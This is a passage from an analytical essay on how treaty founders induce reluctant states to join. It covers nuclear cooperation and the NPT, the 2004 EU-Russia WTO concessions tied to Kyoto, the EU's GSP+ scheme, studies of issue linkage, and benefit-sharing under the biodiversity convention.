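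Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often slow a developing country's progress towards weapons. Cooperation gives scientists more independence and foreign contacts, so they can pursue their own research or leave for better jobs abroad. He studied Yugoslavia under Tito, where the state struggled to keep its experts working on what it wanted. One case cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that training more physicists does not always bring a country closer to a bomb.

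Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things and the outcome is rare. If a typical state has a 0.3% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and civilian help doubles it, the chance over ten years rises from about 3% to about 6%. That increase is serious for an agency that helps a hundred countries, but about 94% of the recipients would still not start a programme. The evidence against sensitive assistance is stronger, since a state that gets a reprocessing plant can skip one of the hardest steps in making a weapon.

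### Guarantees and threats

If the technology offered was modest and sometimes dangerous, other inducements may have done more to bring states into the NPT. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, argues that the superpowers combined a standard offer to all states with bribes and threats for particular ones.

In his model, two rivals each decide whether to arm. A state that arms alone gains influence worth z and pays c for its weapons, while its rival loses z. If both arm, each simply loses c, and if neither does, each gets zero. The superpowers offer a reward a for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty d for staying out. A state that means to comply will join if

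a + d ≥ z − c

This version of the joining condition is the same whether or not the rival joins. If z is 10 and c is 4, the reward and the penalty must add up to at least 6. If civilian technology is worth 2, a military guarantee or a threat must provide the remaining 4.

A treaty that offers every state enough to satisfy the most reluctant one is wasteful. Suppose three states would join in return for benefits worth 1, 3 and 9 respectively. Offering each of them 9 would cost 27. The founders could instead write a treaty worth 1 to each member, privately give the second state another 2, and leave the third outside. That would cost 4, plus the expense of punishing the third state and negotiating the private deal.

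Verdier thinks this is roughly what happened. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and other states with no serious interest in nuclear weapons ratified quickly and would have done so for much less than the treaty offered. NATO members and the Soviet Union's allies already had a superpower's protection. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out.

He then tested the argument on 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. The table gives each factor's estimated effect on the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so.

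| Factor | Change in the ratification rate |
|---|---|
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| Larger American aid per person (one standard deviation) | +4% |
| Higher national income per person (one standard deviation) | −35% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

The guarantee looks far more powerful than the aid, but the comparison has problems. Most guarantees were older than the treaty, and states could keep them without ratifying, so they were not strictly payments for joining. The effect of guarantees also appears only when Verdier treats the Rio Pact, the alliance between the United States and Latin America, as a special case. Its members were slower to ratify, and he has no firm explanation for that. The effect of aid appears only when he leaves out a measure of democracy. He did not include nuclear assistance, so the study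 cannot show that guarantees worked better than technology.

South Korea and Taiwan provide better evidence. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It dropped the purchase after the United States threatened to stop delivering fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Much the same happened in Taiwan in 1975–76. The earlier sale of civilian technology did help in these cases, because it gave Washington something to withhold. Bell (2023) counts such leverage over civilian programmes among the main American tools against proliferation, alongside military and economic power.

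Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the bargain and the threats differently. They argue that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily, while a few wanted weapons whatever others did. Coercing those few was practical for the superpowers only because there were so few of them. The superpowers also had to work together, because one that punished its own allies while the other let its allies arm would have put itself at a disadvantage. Coe and Vaynman trace this collusion to the superpowers' earlier experience with France and China, which became less obedient allies once they had the bomb.

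The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that explanation. In his review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he argues that the superpowers changed course because the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States. In his view, both then wanted to stabilize Europe, and the Soviets worried more about West Germany than about China. Whatever their reasons for colluding, the superpowers enforced the treaty together despite being enemies.

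Enforcement weakened when the suppliers disagreed. From 1977 to 1991 they did not meet to update their export controls, and Verdier found that countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of other periods. After the Soviet collapse, the United States had more freedom to press the remaining states to join. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that American dominance made it possible to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995, although many governments thought it unjust. Verdier notes that most states that joined in the 1990s received only what the treaty offered everyone. Ukraine and the other former Soviet republics that received separate deals were exceptions.

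Threats are less effective when a state already has a weapons programme. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) found from data covering 1945 to 2012 that lasting cooperative offers did more than coercion to reverse such programmes. Both approaches may now be harder to use. In a January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute warned that competition among the United States, Russia and China was weakening the tools that had kept other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

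### India: outside the treaty, then exempt from its rules

Canada agreed to supply the CIRUS reactor in the mid-1950s, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes but did not have to admit inspectors. The reactor started in 1960. It used natural uranium, which India could produce itself, and made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. By the mid-1960s India had built its own plant to extract the plutonium. France had published the basic technology for this at a 1955 conference in Geneva, over which Bhabha presided.

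India refused to sign the NPT. China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and the treaty accepted China's weapons but would have barred India from building its own. India had asked the nuclear powers for a security guarantee and had not received one it could rely on. The reactors offered under the treaty would have solved neither problem, and India was already getting reactors from abroad without joining.

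On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. This claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the superpowers had studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals, and Article V of the NPT promised members the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost. But the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned India in 1971 that Canada would not accept this use of its technology. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days of the explosion and ended it in 1976.

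The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States organized to coordinate export controls, as a direct response to the test. A 1978 US law required non-nuclear buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. Previously, a state outside the NPT could buy a reactor by accepting inspections of that reactor alone. The new rule made nuclear trade a benefit largely reserved for NPT members.

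The restrictions slowed India's power programme but did not bring the country into the treaty. India copied Canadian reactor designs, built its own plants and tested weapons again in 1998. By 2008 a shortage of uranium had forced its reactors to run at about half their capacity.

President Bush had meanwhile decided that partnership with India mattered more than making an example of it. In July 2005 he promised to seek full civilian nuclear cooperation with India. India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014. The IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement in August 2008. The suppliers' group, which decides by consensus, still had to make an exception to its rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that resisted. They gave way on 6 September, after India repeated its promise not to resume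 testing.

| | Non-nuclear NPT member | India before 2008 | India after 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None allowed | Kept | Kept |
| Inspections | All nuclear material | A few plants, mostly foreign-supplied | Plants that India lists as civilian |
| Foreign reactors and fuel | Available | Very little | Available |

Supporters of the exemption could point out that more than thirty years of restrictions had failed to disarm India, and that the deal put more of its reactors under inspection. They also praised India for not selling its weapons technology to others. Critics replied that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs. They also argued that India could now keep its weapons and still get the access that NPT members had given up weapons to obtain.

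The critics have the stronger argument about the treaty. The deal did change India's behavior, since it let inspectors into plants they could not have entered before, but India gave up much less for nuclear trade than any non-nuclear member had. The main motive was also strategic, because the United States wanted a closer relationship with India as China grew stronger. American companies gained little commercially and had not begun building a reactor in India by 2025. Other suppliers did better, including Canada, which agreed in 2015 to sell India uranium.

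### When a technology offer spreads the danger

CIRUS was a poor bargain because Canada gave India a good plutonium producer in return for a promise that no inspector could check. India could also fuel the reactor itself. A power reactor that depends on imported enriched fuel is safer to supply because the seller can stop deliveries if the buyer breaks its word, whereas an enrichment plant keeps working after its builders leave. The reactor is safer still if the seller takes back the used fuel, as the Soviet Union did.

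Verdier's inequality also shows how an offer might defeat its purpose. In the earlier example, a state needed a reward and a penalty worth 6 in total, because the influence it could gain was worth 10 and the weapons cost 4. If earlier civilian aid cuts the cost of the weapons to 1, the reward and penalty must total 9, and the founders need the extra 3 just to offset the effect of the aid. India was in this position by 1968, having received the technology before anyone asked it to join.

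Supplying the technology only to members avoids that problem, but a member can use it to cheat. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and its Osirak reactor was to operate under safeguards. After Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme that employed 7,000 people, and inspectors missed it for almost a decade. Inspections then took place only at agreed times and to an agreed extent. The discovery led to stronger inspection rules in the 1990s, including a 1997 model agreement that gave the IAEA wider access.

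Competition among suppliers makes these precautions harder to maintain. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that without a cartel, more suppliers compete for sales, which helps buyers get closer to a weapon. France was willing to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, but South Korea gave it up under American pressure.

States with the most dangerous rivals are the hardest to win over with technology, because they need the largest inducement to give up the bomb and, Fuhrmann's work suggests, are the most likely to misuse civilian help. A country with no such rival can usually receive a reactor safely, but it probably would have joined for a smaller inducement.

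## Trade concessions in exchange for ratification: Russia, Kyoto and the WTO

In May 2004 the European Union eased its conditions for Russia's entry into the WTO, and six months later Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Trade terms have nothing to do with emissions, whereas ozone grants and reactors were closely related to the treaties they helped persuade states to join.

### Why Kyoto needed Russia

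The Kyoto Protocol could become binding only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% of the group's emissions and Russia 17.4%.

If the United States had ratified, the treaty could have taken effect without Russia. But President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, and the industrialized countries other than the United States and Russia together accounted for less than 47% of the group's emissions. From then on, Russia could keep Kyoto from taking effect by not ratifying it.

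### The surplus allowances

Kyoto limited Russia's average emissions in 2008–2012 to their 1990 level. Much of Soviet industry had since collapsed, and emissions fell by about 30% between 1990 and 2000, so Russia could meet its target without cutting emissions further. It could also sell its unused allowances to countries over their own limits. Russia's limit was about 3.3 billion tonnes a year, so a 30% gap left roughly 1 billion tonnes a year to sell. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) cites estimates from 2001 that the sales could earn $4–35 billion a year.

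Those estimates depended on American demand. By 2000 the United States was emitting about 14% more than in 1990, while its Kyoto target was 7% below that level. To cover the difference with allowances, it would have needed about 1.3 billion tonnes a year, more than the entire Russian surplus. Its withdrawal removed most of the demand while the supply stayed the same. A 2004 estimate put Russia's likely income at $150 million to $2 billion a year. Over the whole surplus, that is 15 cents to $2 a tonne, compared with $4–35 before.

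These sums were small beside Russia's oil and gas revenue, which a strict climate treaty might also reduce. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that there would soon be no surplus, because Russia would exceed its 1990 emissions by 2012 if its economy grew by more than 1.25% a year. Most economists disagreed. Environmental Defense, an American group that wanted Russia to ratify, calculated that emissions would reach only 86% of the limit even if the economy doubled. Ratification would therefore cost Russia almost nothing, but it no longer promised much money, and Putin could wait for a better offer.

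### The deal of 21 May 2004

Russia applied to join the world trade system in 1993. By early 2004, its main dispute with the EU concerned natural gas, which Russian industry bought for about a quarter of what Europeans paid. European fertilizer manufacturers, who use gas as a raw material, complained that this gave their Russian competitors an unfair advantage.

For months before it happened, people openly discussed giving Russia WTO concessions in exchange for ratifying Kyoto. In January, EU commissioner Günter Verheugen said in Berlin that the two issues could be seen as a "political package", according to DW's *Fresh Bid to Secure Russian Signature to Kyoto* (2004). He interpreted the link as a Russian attempt to get easier WTO terms in return for signing. On 6 April, the economist Aslund recommended the exchange in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* (2004) and suggested the May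 summit in Moscow as the deadline.

The two sides finished the trade talks just in time for that summit. The table compares what the EU sought with what it got. It draws mainly on Frontline's *A new beginning* (2004) and Digges (2004), a journalist writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona.

| Subject | What the EU had sought | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gas price for Russian industry, per 1,000 cubic metres | World levels, by most accounts | A rise from $27–28 to $37–42 by 2006 and $49–57 by 2010 |
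| State-controlled Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports | An end to it | Gazprom kept it |
| Pipelines | Access for foreign companies | Limited access without transit rights |
| Finance and telecommunications | Opening to foreign companies | Commitments in these and other services |

Russia also accepted average tariff ceilings of 7.6% on industrial goods and 13% on farm goods. It agreed that by 2013 it would reform the charges European airlines paid to fly over Siberia. These terms come from the European Commission's announcement, which a Dutch politics site published as *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004).

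How much the EU gave up on gas depends on what it had wanted. An economist at a Moscow bank told Digges that the EU had demanded a fivefold price increase. But according to European Sources Online, a spokeswoman for Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, had asked only for a price that covered production costs and a minimum profit. The deal met that request but fell far short of a fivefold increase. The agreed rise was also smaller than under Aslund's proposed compromise, which would have raised the price by about 20% a year for five or six years, to $68–82. The Commission described the agreed increases as in line with Russia's own energy strategy, so Russia had apparently promised to do what it already planned.

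Putin linked WTO entry to Kyoto at the press conference. "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO," he said, according to DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004), adding that this was bound to improve Russia's attitude to Kyoto. He promised to speed up ratification but denied that the two matters formed a package. He would not guarantee the result either, saying the decision belonged to parliament. That excuse was weak, because the party that supported him held two-thirds of the seats in the lower house.

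The EU therefore signed first and relied on Russia to follow. In VOA's *Russia, EU Agree on WTO Entry Terms* (2004), a Moscow economist said he was surprised that Russia did not have to ratify Kyoto at once. The risk was smaller than it looked, because Russia was still years from WTO membership and the EU could hold up its accession later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2004 | The EU and Russia sign their WTO deal |
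| 30 September 2004 | The Russian cabinet sends Kyoto to parliament |
| 4 November 2004 | Putin signs the ratification law |
| 18 November 2004 | The UN receives Russia's ratification |
| 16 February 2005 | Kyoto takes effect |
| 22 August 2012 | Russia joins the WTO |

### Whether the trade deal changed Putin's decision

Neither side acknowledged a formal bargain. The evidence for one is the timing and what participants said. Just before the summit, Russia's envoy to the EU, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, said that ratification would depend on whether others satisfied Russia's interests in areas such as the WTO. Alexander Golub of Environmental Defense told Henry and Sundstrom that his organization had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world gas prices. His account is the most specific evidence of an exchange, because it identifies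 a concession that the EU then made. But Environmental Defense had campaigned for ratification, so it had reason to take some credit.

Putin may have already decided to ratify and used the delay to win as many concessions as he could. His prime minister had announced in September 2002 that Russia would ratify, and several people who followed the debate thought Putin had always favored it. But in December 2003 Illarionov declared that Russia could not ratify Kyoto in its existing form, and insisted that he was repeating Putin's words. *Russia Isn't Bluffing on Kyoto*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group opposed to the treaty, took this as proof that the refusal was real. This is weak evidence, because a president who planned to ratify in exchange for concessions would have wanted the EU to hear the same thing.

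Putin also cared about his standing in Europe. French president Jacques Chirac had urged him to ratify in 2003, and shortly before Russia did, its trade minister, German Gref, called ratification mainly a symbolic gesture to improve the country's image. Henry and Sundstrom conclude that image and the WTO mattered most, and that the money from Kyoto mattered little. They argue that Putin would have ratified much earlier if image had been his main concern. This is reasonable, though he also had foreign policy reasons not to ratify. A Greenpeace campaigner noticed that he had retreated from ratification after meeting Bush in 2003.

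Henry and Sundstrom based much of their account on interviews with 14 people in Moscow and Washington. Many of the people they quote had worked for ratification. Putin made the decision almost alone, so nobody they quote could say for certain what persuaded him.

An exchange over timing fits the evidence best, with each side perhaps trading a concession it would have made sooner or later. Putin would probably have ratified eventually, because it cost little and pleased Europe, but he had no reason to do so before the EU signed the WTO deal. The EU might also have given way on gas without Kyoto. Aslund thought the EU's position was weak, since its demands arguably went beyond WTO rules and it had not deregulated its own gas market.

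### What the EU bought

In return for its concession, the EU got the Kyoto Protocol into force. Russia's ratification made the treaty binding on 128 parties, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, including countries such as Japan and Canada that did have to reduce their emissions or pay for reductions elsewhere. The concession cost European governments no money. Part of the burden fell on fertilizer manufacturers, which had to keep competing with companies that used cheap Russian gas.

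The deal led to no cuts in Russian emissions. Russia could even weaken the treaty by selling its surplus allowances, because each one would let the buyer emit another tonne without Russia emitting a tonne less. Founders who count a reluctant state's ratification as a success should also check what the state has promised to do.

Russia did little at first to implement the Kyoto Protocol. Its 2005 implementation plan often gave several ministries the same task and set no concrete targets for reducing emissions. It submitted its first complete emissions inventory in early 2007, after every other industrialized country that had to provide one. Ifri's *Russia and Global Climate Politics* (2014) found that Russia had still not taken serious domestic measures against climate change a decade after ratifying.

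Kyoto's first targets expired at the end of 2012, and Russia refused to accept a new one for the second period, 2013–2020. By then the EU had no comparable offer to make. It could approve Russia's WTO terms only once, but members of a climate treaty have to accept new targets every few years. A yearly payment would have cost the EU more, but the EU could have stopped paying when Russia refused.

The deal was still good for the EU, since Kyoto would not have entered into force without Russia and the EU conceded little. But it is a poor model for a regime that needs lasting effort from the reluctant state.

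### How WTO members bargain with an applicant

The EU had this leverage because existing members set the terms on which a new one joins:

1. A working party, which any member can join, examines the applicant's trade laws and practices.
2. Any member can also demand its own talks with the applicant about tariffs and services.
3. The results go into a single list of commitments. The applicant owes these to all members, so each benefits from what the others have negotiated.
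4. The members approve the final terms, in practice by consensus.

The applicant makes nearly all the concessions, because the members already belong. A member can ask for changes that go beyond the ordinary rules, or for something unrelated to trade, and the applicant has to decide whether membership is worth the concession. Its bargaining position improves only if the members also want something from it, as the EU did from Russia.

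Existing members lose this leverage once the applicant joins, because they can then enforce what it has promised but cannot easily demand more. Before the summit, the head of the European fertilizer manufacturers' association said that "we only have this one opportunity" to change Russian gas prices. Nearly all large economies now belong to the WTO, so founders of a new regime will seldom be able to use WTO accession as Europe did in 2004.

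A WTO member also cannot admit a new country on its own, because accession requires consensus. Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004) reported that Lamy already expected a wait of about two years, but it took eight. Russia did not reach its deal with the United States until late 2006. Georgia, a WTO member that fought a war with Russia in 2008, then withheld its consent until November 2011. It agreed after Russia accepted outside monitoring of trade through Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. Georgia had only about four million people, but the consensus rule let it bargain with Russia much as the Kyoto threshold had let Russia bargain with the EU.

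### Tariff cuts for ratifying conventions: GSP+

The EU also offers trade concessions for ratification through a permanent scheme with published terms. Its Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP) reduces tariffs on about two-thirds of product categories for many developing countries. GSP+, which began in 2005, removes most of those tariffs for economically vulnerable countries that ratify a list of international conventions and promise to carry them out.

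The rules that took effect in 2014 list 27 conventions. Fifteen deal with human and labour rights, eight with the environment, and four with drugs and corruption. The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols are both on the list.

The benefit can be large for a country that exports clothing. The EU's normal tariff on most garments is 12%, which falls to 9.6% under the ordinary scheme and to zero under GSP+. On €1 billion of exports a year, GSP+ therefore saves €96 million compared with the ordinary scheme. The saving continues only while the country remains eligible, so the EU can withdraw it if the country breaks its promises.

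In 2006 El Salvador ratified the International Labour Organization's two main conventions on trade unions, which it had long avoided, because it wanted to keep its tariff cuts under the EU's GSP+ scheme. The following year its supreme court ruled that the right of public employees to form unions was unconstitutional. The EU opened an investigation in 2008, and the risk of losing the tariff cuts helped persuade El Salvador to amend its constitution in 2009.

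The threat did not work on Sri Lanka. The EU found that the country had failed to carry out three human rights conventions, including the one against torture, during and after its civil war. In 2010 it offered to extend the tariff cuts if the government accepted 15 conditions in writing. The government, which had just won the war, refused. It evidently valued its freedom of action more than its garment exports. The EU suspended the cuts that August, and Sri Lanka regained them in 2017, after voters elected a new president who was willing to negotiate.

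Pakistan had ratified the main human rights treaties by the time it entered the EU's GSP+ scheme in January 2014. That December, after a massacre at a school in Peshawar, it ended a moratorium on executions, and it executed more than 300 people in 2015. The treaties restrict the death penalty to the most serious crimes but do not ban it. The EU protested but left Pakistan's tariff cuts in place.

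The scheme is thus fairly good at obtaining ratifications, which are easy to check, and less reliable at changing what governments do. The EU has been reluctant to suspend any country, partly because suspension would first hurt factory workers who had nothing to do with the abuses. Even so, a trade benefit that the EU can withdraw seems to do more than a general promise would. In a 2005 study, the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton found that trade agreements reduced government repression when they made their benefits conditional on human rights standards, but not when they merely mentioned such standards.

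Lee, who studied American environmental groups' positions on trade agreements in *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, argues that such groups are more likely to support an agreement linking trade to another issue if they can help to enforce it. To do so, they depend on international organizations to gather information about compliance. Under GSP+, the EU can get this information from the reports of the UN and labour bodies that already monitor the conventions.

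### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Individual deals cannot show how often linkage works, partly because historians remember the successes. To address this, *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) combined an existing database of military alliances with failed alliance talks described in diplomatic histories. The full dataset covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not.

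Alliance talks are a good place to test whether trade concessions help secure agreement, because governments usually negotiate alliances separately from trade. A government that offers trade concessions during alliance talks is almost certainly doing so to get an agreement. Poast compared talks that included such an offer with similar talks that did not, matching them on factors such as the size of the armies and the number of states involved. From 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

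That estimate is probably too high. Historians write less about failed talks, so some of them may have included trade offers that nobody recorded. When Poast allowed for such gaps, the effect could be no larger than 23 points.

He found the opposite for 1815–1859, when trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. One explanation is that European governments did not yet value freer trade very much. Freer trade became an accepted diplomatic tool only after Britain and France signed a trade treaty in 1860. This explanation would fit the Russian case, in which the EU offered something Putin had made a priority. But the full data contain only 12 trade offers, so a few unusual negotiations could account for much of either result.

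Governments offered trade or aid in only 20 of the 308 negotiations, although two in five negotiations failed. If linkage were easy, they would presumably have tried it more often. They may also have made offers mainly when an alliance already looked likely, and matching cannot fully correct for that because nobody can measure how much each government wanted the alliance.

Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, also examined whether linked agreements lasted. It studied buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals. Their allies are often tempted to abandon them. Buffer states in alliances with trade provisions suffered fewer invasions, and their allies violated the agreements less often, than those in alliances without such provisions. The trade provisions may have given allies another reason to keep their word, but allies may also have offered trade terms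 to the countries they most wanted to protect.

### Farm and industrial goods in trade talks

Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, an early version of her work on farm trade, had many more cases of linkage. Davis studied 267 cases from 1970 to 1999 in which the United States asked Japan or the EU to open a farm market. She scored the link between farm goods and other sectors from zero to three:

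- Zero meant that the talks covered only farm goods.
- One meant a loose agenda that included other sectors.
- Two was for the Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s.
- Three was for the Uruguay Round of 1986–1994, in which governments had to accept or reject the whole package, and for legal complaints that combined farm and industrial goods.

Davis then estimated how different factors changed the probability of a major opening of the market, with everything else held at its average.

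| Change | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| From no link to the strongest link | +70 points | +41 points |
| A legal ruling against the policy | +66 points | No clear effect |
| From no threat to the strongest American threat | +38 points | No clear effect |

Of these, only linkage clearly worked on both. In the Uruguay Round, for example, Japanese exporters stood to gain from the whole package. Japan's main business federation pressed the government to be more flexible about farming, and in 1993 Japan ended its ban on imported rice. At a 1998 meeting of Pacific economies, by contrast, each government could choose which parts to accept. Business stayed mostly silent, and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

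However, Davis counted each product as a separate case, so the Uruguay Round alone supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. Much of the evidence for strong linkage therefore comes from one negotiation, which also differed from the others in lasting eight years and having more than one hundred participants. The statistics cannot fully separate the effect of the package from the round's other unusual features. Japan and the EU also already belonged to the trade regime, and they had much more to lose if a world trade round failed than an outsider has to lose by ignoring a new treaty.

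## A share of the proceeds: genetic resources and the deep seabed

A country that qualifies for GSP+ gets lower tariffs straight away, but one that accepts a share of a regime's future income may wait decades to receive anything. Two UN treaties relied on this kind of promise. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea offered poorer states part of the earnings from mining the deep seabed. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) offered species-rich states part of what companies earn from those states' plants, animals and microbes. Negotiators call this benefit-sharing, which means giving others part of the gains from a resource or technology without greatly changing relative power.

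### What a promised share is worth

Suppose a country lets a drug company collect plant samples in return for 1% of the sales of any drug that comes from them. One sample in 10,000 leads to a drug, which reaches the market after twelve years and then sells for $500 million a year for ten years. The country receives $5 million a year for those ten years, which at a discount rate of 5% is worth about $21.5 million today, so each sample is worth about $2,150 to the country. At 10%, it is worth just under $1,000.

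The promise costs the company almost nothing at first, and the company never has to pay for samples that lead nowhere. It becomes a problem when people expect the resource to be valuable. If r is the share, p the chance that the income appears and V the present value of that income, the promise adds rpV to what the recipients expect to gain by joining and subtracts the same amount from what the payers expect to gain. A promise large enough to attract poor states may therefore keep rich ones out, and proposals to share profits from AI would carry the same risk.

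### The biodiversity bargain

Before the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), collectors could usually take wild plants and seeds from a country without paying. Most species live in tropical developing countries, but most companies that could profit from them were in rich ones. The CBD recognized each state's right to control access to its genetic resources, meaning material from living things that contains useful genes. In return for access, users would share their results and profits. States also accepted duties to protect nature.

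The convention took effect in December 1993 and has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). It is hard to say how many joined for a share of the proceeds, because a poor country could also join for the grants and risk little. The convention promised developing countries grants for their incremental costs, a formula that the ozone treaty's members had agreed on two years earlier, and many of its duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate".

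The United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, refused to sign the convention in 1992. President George H. W. Bush's government objected to the terms on patents, technology transfer and finance. President Bill Clinton signed it a year later, but the Senate has never voted on it.

### From permit to payment

The CBD left most of the details to national laws, which a company could ignore once it had taken a sample home. The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty, tried to close that gap. Countries adopted it in October 2010 and it took effect in October 2014, according to SPNHC's *Access and Benefit Sharing*, a guide for natural history collections. Where countries have put it into law, a company follows these steps:

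1. It asks the provider country for permission before it starts research. This is called prior informed consent. Indigenous and local communities may also have to agree if they have rights over the resource.
2. It signs a contract on mutually agreed terms. The protocol's annex, reproduced in CBD's *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*, lists access fees, milestone payments, royalties and joint ownership of patents among the possible payments. The company can also share its research results.
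3. The provider country issues a permit and registers it internationally, so that the company can prove it obtained the material legally.
4. The company's home country checks that proof. In the EU, for example, companies have to declare that they followed the rules when they receive research funding and again when they finish developing a product.
5. The company pays whatever the contract requires.

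The CBD secretariat calls user countries' duty to support compliance a significant innovation. Without it, a provider country would have to pursue a foreign company in foreign courts.

South Africa's rooibos tea agreement is one contract that produced money. The Khoi and San peoples knew the plant long before anyone sold it commercially, and a San council asked for a share of the trade in 2010. The industry disputed the claim for years before agreeing in 2019 to pay 1.5% of the price that processors pay farmers. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (roughly $700,000), which the Khoi and San divided equally.

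The product covered by that contract already existed and sold well, which was an unusual advantage. Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute signed a more speculative contract with the drug company Merck in 1991, before the convention. Merck paid a little over $1 million and promised royalties on any drug it developed from the institute's samples. No such drug reached the market, so the institute never received a royalty.

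### What countries have received

Governments published their first national reports on the Nagoya Protocol in 2026. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026) reviewed all 103 and found that countries had received about $54 million in total. Sixty-five countries had laws on access and benefit-sharing, but only 22 reported receiving any money. Five countries received 92% of the total.

| Country | Total received | Reporting period | Average per year |
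|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | About 8 years | $4.2 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | About 7 years | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | Nearly 8 years | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | About 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | About 25 years | $80,000 |

The 22 countries together received an average of $6.2 million a year. The ozone fund collected almost sixteen times as much in its first eight years as these countries reported over a similar period. The real total for benefit-sharing is probably somewhat higher, since 39 members' reports were missing and some countries left the question blank. The figures also exclude training and shared research.

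Some of the money also came from companies in the provider countries, although the convention's bargain was aimed mainly at foreign users. South African companies pay the rooibos levy. India's 2014 guidelines charged manufacturers 0.1–0.5% of their sales, and in 2018 an Indian court ruled that domestic companies had to share benefits too. A fixed percentage of existing sales seems to raise money more reliably than a royalty on products that have yet to be developed.

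Some of the money pays for administration rather than going to nature or the people who look after it. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of the total the country reported receiving.

### Why the payments are small

Few samples turn into products, and those that do take years. A single country also has little bargaining power, because many species live in more than one country and different species often produce similar chemicals. If one government asks for a high royalty, a company can look elsewhere, and 38 of the 103 reporting countries had no law that would make it pay.

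The permits are expensive even when the resource turns out to be worthless. Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a large company spends several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year complying with more than one hundred national laws. A few spend over $10 million, more than all the reporting countries together receive in an average year. The two lawyers work for Covington & Burling, which advises drug and food companies, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the biodiversity convention's new fund, so they have a reason to emphasize these costs. They also do not name the companies. But their payment figures come from governments, and the convention's secretariat found similar totals.

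In the earlier example, a sample was worth about $2,150 to the provider country. If the permit costs $10,000 in legal work, a royalty that small cannot justify it, and both sides would be better off with a simpler system.

Much use of genetic resources also falls outside the rules. The United States is party to neither the convention nor the protocol, so it has no treaty duty to check what its companies use. The protocol generally covers only material that users obtained after October 2014, which leaves out much of what botanic gardens, seed banks and laboratories already held.

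The largest gap concerns digital sequence information. Scientists publish genetic sequences in open databases, and a company can download one and make the gene in its own laboratory without touching a sample. Fourteen of the 22 countries that received money have laws covering this information. These laws are hard to enforce because a company may compare thousands of sequences from many countries to develop a single product.

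### The Cali Fund

The convention's members agreed in 2022 to create a common system for digital sequences and in 2024 created the Cali Fund to collect the money. Companies in industries that use the data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue each year. They do not have to identify the sequences they used or negotiate with each country.

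The two rates produce the same payment when profit is 10% of revenue. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $400 million in profit would owe $4 million at the first rate and $2 million at the second. If very profitable companies can choose, they will pay on revenue. At 0.1%, the fund would need contributions from companies with $1 trillion in combined revenue to raise $1 billion a year. A draft study for the convention's secretariat estimated that the system could raise between $5 million and $1 billion a year.

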